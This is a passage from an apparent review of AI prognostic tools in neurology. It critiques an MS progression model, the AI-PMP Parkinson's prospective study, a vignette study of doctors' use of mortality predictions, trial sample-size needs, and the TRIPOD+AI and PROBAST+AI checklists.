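| **Primary progressive** | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| **Secondary progressive** | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| **EDSS 5.5 or below** | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
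| **EDSS above 5.5** | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The model ranked patients less well in the progressive phases and at higher levels of disability. However, the area under the precision-recall curve was higher in the progressive phases because worsening is more common in them.

De Brouwer and colleagues suspect that the smaller groups gave the model too little data to learn from. That may be part of the reason, but the training data still included about 2,400 secondary progressive patients. Patients within that group may also be more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Training the model on an equally small sample of relapsing-remitting patients would help separate the two explanations.

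The paper does not report results by sex or ethnic group. It also excludes the 36% of otherwise eligible patients who had fewer than three recent EDSS scores. This group includes many newly diagnosed patients, who face some of the most important treatment decisions.

### AI-PMP, a small prospective study

All of these studies looked back at existing records. In a prospective study, researchers fix the tool and the outcome before the results come in, so they can't adjust either to suit them. *AI-based Progression and Medication Response Prediction in Parkinson's Disease* (Del Campo, Hadjidimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol for AI-PMP, a prospective European study. The researchers planned to follow 100 people who were five to ten years into the disease for 12 months. AI-PROGNOSIS's *Newsletter #11* (2026) reported in November that recruitment had finished with 103 participants.

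In the study by Del Campo and colleagues, patients have a full examination and genetic profiling, and a smartwatch and phone app collect data between visits. The study will mainly test whether a model can predict motor progression within the year. The team will measure discrimination, calibration and agreement, and compare the model's forecasts with clinicians'. This comparison is valuable because few studies of these diseases have checked both tools and clinicians against a later outcome. A second model predicts side effects of treatment, and the team will also examine whether people keep using the app.

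The definition of progression is a weakness. A patient counts as having progressed if the motor score on medication rises by more than three points or the total drug dose rises by more than 10%. A rise of four points is therefore enough, although Vijayakumari and colleagues cite research that puts the smallest clinically important worsening at 4.63. The dose also depends on what the neurologist decides to prescribe. If neurologists see the model's forecasts during the year and raise the dose by more than 10% for patients at high risk, those patients will count as having progressed even if their disease has not worsened.

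With 103 patients, the study is large enough to expose a very poor model but not to measure a good one precisely. If half the patients progress and the model's AUC is 0.75, the 95% interval will be about 0.66 to 0.84. If only a fifth progress, it will be about 0.62 to 0.88. Comparisons with clinicians will be just as uncertain. If the model alone is right about 20 patients and the clinicians alone are right about 10, the model would be almost ten percentage points more accurate, but the P value would be 0.10. These figures are our own calculations. The sample is also too small to check calibration well or compare subgroups. AI-PROGNOSIS, the project behind the study, fairly calls it a proof of concept that aims for preliminary evidence of clinical usefulness.

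### Better decisions and better health

An accurate forecast helps patients only if someone acts on it and the action works. Agreement with the neurologist is an especially bad guide to whether a tool will help patients, because a tool that always agreed would never change a decision.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, studied how a forecast affects doctors. They asked 51 American cancer specialists to read three short descriptions of imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer. For each one, the doctors estimated how long the patient would live and said whether they would recommend palliative care and a discussion of future care. They then reread the description with one added sentence giving an algorithm's prediction, and answered the same questions.

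After doctors saw the algorithm's prediction, the share of their estimates that were accurate rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, a gain of 20.9 percentage points (95% interval 13.9 to 27.9). The study randomised only the wording of the prediction. Accuracy rose by 27.4 points when the prediction was a life expectancy in months, but by only 2.0 points when it compared the patient with the doctor's other patients, using phrases such as "a poor prognosis". The 20.9-point gain is a before-and-after difference, and the study had no control group that answered twice without the algorithm.

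The predictions also did not come from an algorithm. Parikh and colleagues took the correct answers from a published prognostic index, adjusted after advice from specialists, and wrote each prediction as a range of months around the correct answer. For a patient with a reference answer of 21 months, the prediction was 18 to 24 months, and any estimate within a third of 21 counted as accurate. A doctor who copied the prediction was therefore certain to be right. The result shows that doctors will use a prediction when they are given one. The South Korean doctors in the encephalitis and meningitis study had a harder task because they saw a real model's forecasts, including its mistakes.

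Across 153 pairs of answers, the doctors changed their recommendation on future-care discussions in only about two (1.3%) and on palliative care in about one (0.7%). This may be weak evidence about forecasts in general, because guidelines recommend both the discussions and palliative care for all three patients, however long they are likely to live.

These findings do not establish that neurological patients would benefit. The vignettes described fictional patients, so effects on health could not be measured. They also concerned death within months or a few years, while a neurologist treating MS usually needs to forecast disability and choose between drugs. Existing prognosis tools for MS are often wrong, and a doctor who trusts a wrong forecast may do worse than one who has none.

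Register data can't establish how much high-efficacy drugs reduce progression in the patients a tool rates as high-risk. In DAAE-M's highest-risk group, 15.2% of patients who spent most of the five years on a high-efficacy drug became secondary progressive, compared with 40.6% of those on a low-efficacy drug. This difference may not be due to the drugs, because progression can itself lead to a change of drug. Nor does anyone know at the first visit which drug a patient will take for most of the next five years. When Fuchs and colleagues grouped patients by the drug they were taking at the start, the difference was smaller, with 25.4% progressing on a high-efficacy drug and 35.5% on a low-efficacy one. Patients on no drug at the start had a risk of 29.3%, lower than those on a low-efficacy drug, which suggests that the groups, matched only on age, sex, disease duration and EDSS, still differed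 in other ways.

Showing a benefit requires a randomised trial in which some neurologists receive the tool's forecasts and others do not, and examiners who don't know which patients were in which group later measure disability. Randomising whole clinics is better than randomising single patients, because a neurologist who learns from the tool may also start treating the comparison patients differently. De Brouwer and colleagues call for a study of the tool's impact in practice, and in 2024 they knew of no such study for any MS prognostic model.

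A randomised trial of whether a prognosis tool improves outcomes can need a very large number of patients. Suppose 20% of patients worsen within two years, and the tool changes the treatment of one patient in ten, halving the risk for those patients. The overall rate falls only to 19%, and a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more efficient trial would run the tool on everyone but randomise only the patients whose treatment it would change. It would then compare rates of 20% and 10%, which requires about 200 patients in each group. These calculated group sizes don't include the extra patients needed when clinics are randomised.

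### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

Two checklists help readers judge studies of these tools. TRIPOD+AI (2024), which replaces the 2015 version, lists 27 items that researchers should report. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), an update of a 2019 tool, helps reviewers judge whether a study's methods could have biased its results. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both checklists are still in use. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score papers against TRIPOD+AI, and *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review, applies PROBAST+AI.

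| | TRIPOD+AI: what to report | PROBAST+AI: what to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome definition** | The outcome, the time horizon, and how and when assessors measured it | Whether the definition, measurement and timing were suitable and the same for everyone |
| **Blinding** | Any steps to blind the assessors | Whether assessors knew the information that went into the model |
| **Sample size** | How researchers arrived at it and why it was sufficient | Whether it was adequate |
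| **Calibration** | Calibration as well as discrimination, preferably with a plot | Whether researchers evaluated it appropriately |

PROBAST+AI is the stricter of the two. If the answer to any of its questions about how a model was tested is "no" or "probably no", that part of the study is rated at high risk of bias. PROBAST+AI also covers leakage between training and test data. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* notes that PROBAST+AI added criteria on whether the data represent the patients who will use the tool.

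A paper can satisfy a reporting checklist and still have the weakness the checklist was meant to reveal. De Brouwer and colleagues followed the 2015 version of TRIPOD. They report making no sample-size calculation because the register's size was fixed, and they appear to treat blinding as not applicable. The neurologists scored their patients before the model existed, but they usually knew a patient's earlier EDSS scores, which are among the model's most important inputs. A neurologist who remembers last year's score may be reluctant to record a very different one.
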